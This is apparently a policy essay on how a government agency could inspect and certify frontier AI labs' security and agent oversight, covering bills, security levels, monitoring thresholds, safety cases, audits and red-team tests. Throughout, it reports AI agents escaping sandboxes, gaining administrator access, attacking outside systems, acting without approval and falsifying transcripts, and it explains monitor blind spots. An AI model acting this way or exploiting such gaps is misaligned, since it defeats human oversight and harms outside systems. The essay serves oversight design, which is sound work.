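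The proposal's analogies include bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and the Defense Department staff who work inside contractors' factories. Examiners would be limited to national security, which would keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. The proposal describes continuous supervision against a written standard, but no certificate. An agency could add a certificate fairly easily, since examiners who judge safeguards against a hazard level already make most of the finding it would record. The framework doesn't define which companies it covers, set penalties for a frontier lab that refuses access, or give the lab a way to appeal.

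Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. Part of the bill's definition of superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research. Labs already report that their current agents do this, so the ban's breadth would depend heavily on how officials interpret the rest of the definition. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place. Both plans give the government a reason to inspect labs, because outsiders can't easily tell how much of the research a model is doing.

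### After the midterms

No bill described here has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that in September the FRONTIER Act was still with the House committees that received it on the day it was introduced. Kelley reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it that month. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Lieu wants his shutdown bill passed before then. Trahan's revision is more likely to get its real start in the next Congress.

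The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win those votes, since several Republican senators already favour action.

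A veto would be harder to overcome. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to reach those totals, and Wiblin expects those votes to be difficult to win without weakening the rules. He thinks there is a better chance of passing measures that both parties already like, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and perhaps shutdown powers.

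Wiblin suggests, as one example, that Congress could require labs to secure their weights against theft by China before they train more powerful models. This comes close to half of what a pipeline certificate would cover. Someone would have to decide whether a lab's security was good enough, and the lab would have to wait for that decision. Members of Congress who would never vote for an AI licensing agency might vote for such a requirement.

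## What standard would a lab's security and oversight have to meet?

An official judging a lab's security needs a written standard. No law contains a detailed one for research pipelines, and the wording of labs' own safety policies is mostly too vague for an inspector to apply. Twelve companies had published such policies by 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches the company's "Critical" danger level during development needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An internal group advises on what is sufficient, and leadership can accept or reject the advice.

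*openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum discussion site for AI safety researchers, finds the same problem in policies that promise "acceptable" risk. Its example is from July, when OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks because the model had got around its sandbox, and had restored access weeks later under new monitoring. The decision may have been right, but an inspector would have had no written threshold to check it against.

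### Rules, outcomes and risks

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants, medical records, payment cards and other fields. It sorts the requirements by how much discretion each leaves to the company.

A prescriptive requirement specifies the measure a lab must take. For example, a lab might be required to run model-written code only in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. An inspector can check this by looking at the configuration and trying to connect, and two inspectors will usually agree on whether the lab complies. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that this clarity made the strict rules for contractors with classified information easier to follow. But a lab can comply fully and still be exposed. OpenAI's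 sandboxes might well have met this rule in July, because the agents got out through the shared package service. Companies may also stop thinking about security once they have taken every measure on the list.

An outcome-based requirement, such as "No agent in training can reach a system outside the lab," sets the result and leaves the method to the company. This one covers the package service and any other route the rule's drafters didn't think of. The federal rules for high-risk chemical plants, which lapsed in 2023, worked this way. They set 18 objectives, such as deterring theft, and each plant wrote a plan for meeting them. A university that stored dangerous chemicals in one building could focus on securing that building's doors, whereas a prescriptive rule might have made it fence the campus. But the inspector's job is much harder under an outcome-based rule, because someone has to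 judge whether the plan would work, and opinions on that differ. Even if one attempt to break out of a sandbox fails, another might succeed.

Risk-informed requirements become stricter as the danger grows. OpenAI already does something similar. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company reserves its strictest safeguards for work on GPT-6 Astra and on models or tasks involving hacking. An inspector can easily check whether a lab applied the safeguards for a given tier, but will find it harder to check whether the lab put the model in the right tier, because the lab runs the capability tests and a high result can delay its work. Many Astra jobs were still on hold in August while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

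Mitch and colleagues suggest combining detailed and flexible rules in any mandatory scheme covering high-risk AI developers. Access controls, for example, could follow detailed rules, while companies could have more freedom in how they guard against disloyal staff. Two of the drawbacks they find in flexible rules matter less here. Small firms struggle to write security plans, and regulators struggle to review thousands of them, but an agency supervising five to ten labs could read every plan closely. Flexible rules would still be subjective, however, and the researchers had too little public data to say which kind of requirement produces the best security.

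### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) sets out a widely used scale for security against the theft of model weights. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a lab at that level should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attacker the lab should keep out | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
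| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

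The attacker's budget is a thousand times larger at SL5 than at SL3, so moving up one level can require a very different building, staff and network. The RAND report defines the levels by outcome, but it also recommends measures for reaching them, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. An inspector could check these measures and then commission a penetration test of matching strength. To test SL3, an agency could plausibly hire ten professionals for a few months. Nobody can stage a realistic billion-dollar attack, so an SL5 certificate would depend much more on checking the measures. Mitch and colleagues propose a mandatory scheme, intended partly to protect against nation-states, in which government teams would carry out penetration tests.

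Later standards more often define security by the attackers it should stop than by a numbered level. The March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI set SL3 as a minimum, but the final text, from July 2025, has no fixed level. Developers that sign must instead state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least outsiders without state backing, as well as insiders. An inspector can test security against that stated goal, though the developer has some say in how ambitious the goal is.

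*openai has already ended an internal pause* notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relate their policies to RAND's scale. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections intended to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that singled out the company. That goal is probably a little short of SL3 on RAND's scale. No independent assessor appears to have published which level any frontier lab meets today, and a lab's stated goal is weak evidence of its actual security.

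The scale also measures attackers by their people, time and money, so it is little help in assessing an AI agent that already has an account on the cluster. The OpenAI agents that gained administrator access in July had no budget. The EU code partly addresses this by treating a model as an insider threat if it tries to copy itself out or sabotage its developer. But a certificate would need separate oversight requirements to cover most of what an agent might do inside a pipeline.

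### Oversight that an inspector could check

Oversight has no five-level scale, but the details OpenAI has published since the Hugging Face attack suggest what checkable requirements might look like. The requirements below are illustrations and do not appear in any law or bill.

| Subject | Illustrative requirement | Evidence an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and monitoring | Both run on every job in which a covered model can use tools | The cluster's own list of jobs, matched against the monitoring records |
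| Permissions and network access | Training and test machines have no route to the internet, and an agent's credentials expire with its job | Live connection attempts and a list of active credentials |
| Human approval | A named person agrees before an agent publishes software, obtains new credentials or edits monitoring code | Approval records, including refusals |
| Response to alerts | A trained person opens a priority alert within 15 minutes | Alert records and an unannounced drill |
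| Power to halt | Any responder on duty can cut off a job's model output within a minute | A timed stop of a job that the inspector picks |
| Independent sign-off | One approver works outside the project's chain of command and can refuse alone | Signed decisions and a chart of who reports to whom |

A rule that requires full monitoring of named categories of work is better than one that sets an overall percentage. Before July, a company-wide figure for OpenAI could have looked respectable while the riskiest evaluations ran without the software that checks a model's reasoning. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. By November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*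 (2026).

The system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. If they find something suspicious, other models examine the monitored model's reasoning and actions, and can go through the whole record before calling a person. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A lab in a hurry would therefore have a reason to narrow the coverage, so an inspector should get the list of jobs from somewhere other than the monitoring team.

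OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet connection, and it has its strongest models continually try to break out. An inspector would have to check that the network is configured to match such a policy, because reading the policy alone would not reveal a configuration error. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet by exploiting an error in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

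Software should enforce the approval rule, because models sometimes act without approval. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, went ahead with tasks without permission in internal tests and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Approval records also need scrutiny. If one employee approved 400 requests in an afternoon and refused none, the lab has formally complied but probably has no real human check.

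The power to halt is the easiest of these to test. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that gives each research job an identity number. The software running a model checks that number with Control Room whenever the job requests output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds of a stop order, and that all requests fail if Control Room breaks down. The research program may keep running without the model, so a script that an agent had already launched might continue. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system. An inspector could run an independent test in an afternoon by ordering a stop and timing it.

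### Putting numbers on "adequate monitoring"

Suppose a law required "adequate monitoring of AI agents during research". A lab and an inspector could argue over that phrase for years. A measurable version might read:

> The lab monitors every training run, evaluation and internal job in which a covered model can use tools. A trained responder opens each priority alert within 15 minutes of the action that caused it. If another 15 minutes pass and nobody has recorded a reason to clear the alert, software stops the job. The monitor catches at least 292 of the 300 violations that inspectors plant each year.

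When a response deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they couldn't, the company expected them to pause the activity. A job could therefore run for an hour after the system detected a problem, and even longer after the problem occurred. The malicious package that an Anthropic model published spread to 15 real systems in about an hour.

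OpenAI did much better in September. BusinessToday reports that monitoring flagged the DNS escape within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The total could be as long as 18 minutes, so this response might still have narrowly failed the illustrative rule. An agency would have to set a specific limit, and it could reasonably choose 20 minutes.

Inspectors would plant 300 harmless actions that look like forbidden ones, such as a request to a decoy server, and the monitor would have to catch at least 292. A monitor that catches 99 percent of violations would nearly always pass, while one that catches 95 percent would nearly always fail. A test with only 60 planted violations and no misses allowed would also screen out the weaker monitor, which would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). But the better monitor would have only about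 a 55 percent chance (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55).

A lab would prove that it met the standard with its list of jobs, the full record of each agent's actions, and the times of every alert, review and stop. These records would have to be protected from editing, including by agents. OpenAI recommends storage that allows data to be written only once, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

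Even this rule would have missed one of the failures before the Hugging Face attack. If the staff who dismissed the alert of 27 June had opened it promptly and entered a reason, the records would have shown perfect compliance. An inspector would also need to judge the reasons given for a sample of cleared alerts, which brings back some of the subjectivity that the numbers were meant to remove.

Planted violations are also limited, because they resemble what inspectors already know to look for. OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the July attack through its new system, and BusinessToday reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that attack, so a new kind of escape would be a harder test.

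### Safety cases before training

Fixed thresholds suit measures such as response times, but whether it is safe to start a particular training run depends on the combination of the model, the tasks and the surrounding systems. To judge this, OpenAI has turned to safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in its setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries.

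OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

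The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, a lab would use agents and people to find training tasks that reward cheating. It would also track whether models notice that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. For containment, it would attack its own sandboxes and every service a model could touch, including any store of saved internet pages. In the July attack, a safety case that had to account for each connected service would at least have drawn attention to the package service. For monitoring, an unanswered priority alert would pause the run automatically, which is firmer than the August expectation that staff would pause it.

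卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes who would sign off on a training run. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The lab has a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new flaw later undermines the argument. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is sound.

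A single veto is a stronger safeguard than a majority vote, and a written dissent gives an inspector a concern to investigate first. But all of these people work for the company, and their shares and careers may depend on the next model. An agency could ask for one approver from outside, or read the dissent reports itself and look for objections the lab never answered.

OpenAI has begun to put some of this into practice. Raj reports that under Control Room, every research job in which agents call on a model needs an approved safety case. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express notes that they leave out internal and external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its formal compliance document for California and the EU, covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight. OpenAI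 could also legally withdraw the guidelines at any time.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that regulators could use safety cases to assess compliance, mainly because an explicit argument makes gaps easier for outsiders to spot and because a developer can choose the methods that suit a given system. But the developer writes the case and naturally presents its strongest evidence, so the quality of the inspection would depend on whether the agency's staff could see what was missing.

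Many of these cases would use the model's written reasoning as evidence, but that reasoning is becoming less dependable. Software can find a plan to cheat in it only if the model writes down what it intends. OpenAI tests for this property, which it calls monitorability, during training and before deployment. Its guidelines also advise labs to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards, because a model whose score depends on its reasoning could learn to write harmless reasoning and cheat anyway.

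InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The company therefore wants labs to show, before a model passes a first capability threshold, that they can still monitor it. A test of the monitor on last spring's model is weak evidence of how well it will work on this autumn's. Inspectors should also include some planted violations that are visible only in the model's actions, not in its reasoning.

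### Is the science too immature?

The obvious objection to certification is that there is no agreed measure of AI safety, so a certificate would officially endorse guesswork. There is good evidence that an agreed measure is lacking. OpenAI proposes to base its capability thresholds largely on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says more research is needed to determine which precautions are adequate, as quoted in *openai has already ended an internal pause*.

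The usual reply is to certify security and process first. Even without a theory of machine intentions, an inspector can check whether a test range has a live internet connection, whether a stop order works in 35 seconds and how many people can copy the weights. Several of the failures behind the 2026 incidents were ordinary security and process failures like these. Imperfect measures can also support good decisions. In tests, OpenAI found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor, and it shelved the release even though it had no perfect test of honesty.

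*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine whole companies, including internal deployment, and warns that audits could become a checkbox exercise. It defines four levels of assurance by how much an auditor can establish without trusting the company. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the highest level. A certificate issued soon would therefore depend partly on the lab's honesty.

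The reply also works better for some requirements than for others. A standard can already include requirements for job lists, halt times, access rights and sign-offs. Containment and detection are less settled, because a sandbox that held one model may not hold the next, and a detection rate applies only to the kinds of violation that inspectors tried. The standard could cover these too, with thresholds that the agency revises as models improve. It should not require that a model's goals be safe, because inspectors could not verify this. The objection is therefore a strong argument against certifying that a lab's AI is safe, but a much weaker one against certifying that the lab can monitor and stop its agents.

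The labs may write a standard before any government does. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The labs know better than anyone which controls work on a training cluster, but they would also be setting the thresholds for their own inspections. Mitch and colleagues warn that industry-led standards may be less strict than government-led ones.

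## How would an inspection run, from registration to certificate?

The fullest published design is SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment), a hypothetical regime described in a 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues. Congress would have to create it. An AI Safety and Security Institute, rebuilt from today's CAISI inside the Commerce Department, would run the regime. A lab would register its models, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan. It would then undergo inspections and government penetration tests, and file regular reports.

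SAFE-AI is narrower than a pipeline certificate. It aims to prevent the theft, misuse and compromise of models, so it deals much more with security than with oversight of a lab's own agents. It also leads to an approved plan and "good standing", not a certificate. But its steps would work for both security and oversight, since inspectors already reading a lab's records could check its oversight on the same visit.

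### Registration, tier and security plan

A lab would first file details of its training runs through a secure portal, including the estimated number of operations, the type of model and the source of the computing power. These details would determine its tier. In the study's illustrative thresholds, Tier 1 covers training runs above 10^26 operations, Tier 2 covers those from 10^23 to 10^26, and Tier 3 covers everything below. Tier 3 developers would certify themselves, and Tier 2 developers would be audited yearly against baseline rules. Tier 1 labs would have to plan for attacks by nation-states and accept government penetration tests. Tier 3 has no lower limit, but a real law would need one to exempt students who train small models for coursework.

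Inspectors would then have to check whether the list of runs is complete. A lab might leave out a run through carelessness, or because it regards the model as an experiment. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in is the kind a lab might omit.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to inspect nuclear facilities and verify what states declare. The IAEA compares a state's declarations with what inspectors collect on site and what analysts find in open sources. States must also give it an itemised list of the nuclear material at a facility. Krawec's AI counterpart to this list is a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, servers and network equipment. Krawec considers the inventory hard to introduce now because no international body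 can demand one. A national agency could demand one if the law gave it that power, at least for data centres in its own country.

Inspectors can use the chip inventory to check the list of runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A lab could hardly hide a month's work on that scale from inspectors who had the inventory, the electricity bills and the records of which jobs ran where. Smaller runs would be harder to spot in the total. The agency should also be able to move a lab up a tier based on other evidence, since counting operations alone would miss some capable models.

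Tier 1 and Tier 2 labs would next assess the weaknesses in their systems, infrastructure, staff practices and suppliers, and write a plan for meeting each requirement. For Tier 1, Mitch and colleagues have in mind roughly SL3 to SL4 on RAND's security scale. The most likely problem is that the plan leaves something out, such as a shared service like OpenAI's package service. A reviewer should ask for a list of every system a sandbox can contact and every vendor that runs one, then check it against the lab's network traffic.

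### On site

The institute's staff would do some audits remotely and others in person. On a visit they would look at the buildings and access controls, and interview security staff, developers and executives. Employees would walk them through the training pipeline and the response to a recent incident. The lab would hand over configuration files, permission lists, alert records and the list of jobs on its clusters.

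An inspector's main job is to compare the plan with what people do. Suppose a plan states that nine employees can copy a model's weights. The inspector pulls the permission list directly from the storage system and finds 31 names, because engineers who moved to other teams kept their old access. Nobody lied about the number, but an inspector who only reviewed the plan would have missed the error.

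A lab that gets three weeks' notice can delete those 22 accounts the day before the visit, so some visits should be unannounced. Staff may also speak less freely with a company lawyer in the room. SAFE-AI would let employees report violations confidentially to the regulator, and a report could trigger an inspection. Labs with repeated incidents would get more visits.

Mitch and colleagues concede that government may lack the expertise to keep the requirements up to date, and that labs may do only the minimum. To guard against box-ticking, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an audit when they find something unexpected.

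### How much access is enough?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's findings. A lab can do badly in an audit at a high level, which would mean that the auditor is very sure its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
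| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the lab doesn't mention; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; safety cases; interviews in several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
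| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or the hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Logs across all infrastructure that show any tampering; visits at short notice by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

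The costs are loose estimates. AAL-1 would be too shallow for a pipeline certificate because it covers one system and the auditor largely trusts the company's account of everything else. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the lab's own evaluations to check the results, read the records behind release decisions, and ask staff how those decisions happen in practice. They also confirm that the model they are testing is the one the lab deploys.

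A Tier 1 inspection under SAFE-AI looks closest to AAL-2, with legal powers that a private auditor lacks. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment soon. A certificate issued in the next year or two would therefore probably be at AAL-2. Inspectors at that level could catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but they would have to assume that their samples were representative.

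### What METR could see at OpenAI

The 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested that assumption. OpenAI let in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail. The three investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received more than a thousand transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning.

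Even AAL-1 assumes that auditors can question the model, but METR could not question the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems. They had to request data and work with what OpenAI's staff extracted.

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more when the investigators asked. Its staff had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete the set was, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

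OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts with a much simpler search, for any agent that had used the board. METR drew another 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote them. It concluded that the final set covered a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board. Most of the attack was missing from the first set, though nothing suggests that OpenAI meant it to mislead. Inspectors should check any records a lab selects for them in the same way, against a separate record that the lab did not select.

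Some questions stayed open even with the fuller data. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. METR found no case in which they had succeeded in changing older entries, but could not rule it out. The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR is not confident that it would have noticed if the agents doing the analysis had lied.

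The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned fixes would work. A certifying agency would need answers to most of these questions. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

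OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that, apart from the cuts it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

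An inspector with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation. On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader commenting on a copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American transport accidents. The reader wanted legislation to compel labs to grant this access after sufficiently severe incidents if they would not offer it.

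### Protecting trade secrets

Labs have good reasons to limit what information outsiders take away. An inspector's laptop with a lab's training methods on it would be worth stealing, and someone who inspects three labs in a year could carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

Brundage and colleagues borrow several protections for confidential information from other industries. Auditors can work at the lab, or on locked-down computers that record what they do. In company mergers, "clean teams" see confidential data but stay out of decisions in which it would give them an unfair advantage. An agency could also divide the work, so that one inspector reads training code, another reads security logs, and nobody sees everything. Confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks would apply to every inspector. Krawec adds that labs may be more willing to make declarations if the agency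 keeps them confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

The inspectors need some secrecy too. If a lab can watch their tests, it can prepare for the next round or train its models on the questions. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the lab can't observe or influence. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides during an evaluation, but so far only on small systems outside production.

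Inspectors' notes need the same care. METR's team wrote part of their first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent them the file the next morning. Official inspectors should not have to get their notes back from the company they are inspecting. The agency could keep the notes on its own encrypted machines, in a locked room at the lab if necessary.

Some disputes about access will remain. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor assume the worst, as financial auditors may. A certifier following this rule would treat the relevant requirement as unmet until the company provided the evidence.

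### Attacking a working system

A Tier 1 lab would also face simulated attacks. Mitch and colleagues suggest using hackers from the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who already test defence contractors free of charge. The hackers would attack the model, its infrastructure and the outside software and services it depends on, and report the results to the institute. The lab would need to provide little beyond permission and a contact in case anything went wrong.

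European financial supervisors have years of experience with such tests. The Dutch central bank has run them since 2016, according to DNB (2025), and its method became the basis for TIBER-EU, a European framework for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming", in which testers play the attacker. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires these tests for financial firms that the authorities select. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) has adopted TIBER-EU for the significant banks it supervises.

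Intelligence specialists first work out who could plausibly attack a particular bank, and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's critical live systems, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU*. The bank's defenders don't know it is a test, according to Blaze Information Security's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing for DORA*, so they respond as they would to a real attack. A few other people at the bank must know, so that they can stop the test if it endangers real services.

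Yogosha, a company that sells security testing, says that a firm must be tested at least every three years, though supervisors can change the interval. After each test, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings, a plan to fix the problems and evidence that the test followed the rules.

Under guidance from the ECB (2025), the authority then issues an attestation once its test manager has confirmed that the test followed the framework. The attestation therefore records that a proper test took place, and in principle a bank could receive one even if its defenders never noticed the red team. That gives banks less reason to rig the test, and A&O Shearman notes that the framework heavily emphasises learning. A pipeline certificate would depend on the results, so labs would have more to lose from an honest test. An agency could reduce their incentive to rig it by using the first test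 only to find faults and counting the retest towards the certificate.

In a test of an AI lab, some scenarios should start with an outside hacker and others with an ordinary agent's account. The test would have to show how close the testers came to the weights, whether monitoring detected them, how soon a person responded and whether a stop order worked. Details of how the testers got in should go in a restricted annex.

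Live tests are risky, as the incidents of 2026 showed, so red teams should not run AI agents on a lab's network until someone has checked the containment. A test could also crash a training run and cost the lab a great deal of money, so the lab needs the right to halt it. Each halt should be recorded with a reason, because otherwise a lab could stop any test that was going badly.

European supervisors also want to avoid duplicate tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) lists mutual recognition across EU countries among its aims. A lab with clusters on two continents would want American and European inspectors to recognize each other's inspections.

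### Reports between visits

Between inspections, the agency would rely heavily on what the lab told it. Under SAFE-AI, labs would report significant security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and submit the results of regular network scans. Every quarter they would summarise minor incidents and state how quickly they had detected and responded to problems. Inspectors could compare these figures with the lab's raw alert records at the next audit.

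If the 72-hour rule covered break-ins by a lab's own agents, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by 14 August 2026, almost four weeks before it told the Australian government.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't cover incidents a lab hasn't noticed. Even an honest report from Anthropic for April to June 2026 would have left out a break-in from April, because the company didn't find it until July. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean better security or worse detection. One way to tell which is to plant harmless test incidents and check whether they appear in the lab's next quarterly figures.

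### A fictional inspection

Larkmoor, an invented lab, has 60,000 chips in two clusters. It applies for a certificate and submits its records for July to September. It has registered 14 training runs, one of them above 10^26 operations.

The inspectors begin with the chips. About 8 percent of the work implied by the inventory and the electricity bills is missing from the lab's job list. That is 10.6 million chip-hours, enough at the speed assumed earlier for a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Larkmoor's staff trace the gap to a group of servers that the security team took off the central system in July to run hacking evaluations.

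The inspectors next check the logging. Larkmoor's job list shows 2.4 million agent sessions for the quarter, each covering one agent's work on one task. Software can quickly confirm that every session has a log, but a person needs perhaps 20 minutes to compare a log with independent network and machine records and decide whether it is complete. The inspectors therefore check a random sample of 300 sessions, which takes about 100 hours.

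If 1 percent of sessions were unlogged or had incomplete logs, the chance that all 300 sampled sessions looked fine would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Inspectors would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad session.

All 300 are complete. The inspectors can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the listed sessions have a logging fault. But 1 percent of the 2.4 million sessions is 24,000, and only about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If 700 of Larkmoor's sessions had gone that badly wrong, the sample would have had only about an 8 percent chance of including any of them. Random samples are good for checking that a system covers nearly everything, but inspectors also have to search the whole record for warning signs to find a rare disaster.

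The inspectors then plant 300 harmless actions that Larkmoor's monitor should flag, and it flags every one. The illustrative standard in the previous section required 292. This result supports only the claim that the monitor misses fewer than about 1 percent of violations, because a monitor that misses one in 100 would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging all 300.

Both figures assume 300 independent chances to find a fault, but faults are often linked. Logging tends to fail for a whole job at once, when someone sets the job up wrongly. If the inspectors had saved time by reading 30 sessions from each of 10 jobs, they would still have read 300 logs. But if logging had failed in 1 percent of jobs, their sample would have had only about a 10 percent chance of including one of those jobs (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096).

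The planted actions have this weakness too, because they were 30 variations on each of 10 kinds of violation. If a monitor either recognises a kind of violation or misses it completely, the inspectors effectively ran only 10 tests. A monitor that misses a quarter of all kinds would still catch all 10 about 6 percent of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). Even this figure assumes the inspectors drew the 10 kinds at random from everything that could go wrong, which nobody can do.

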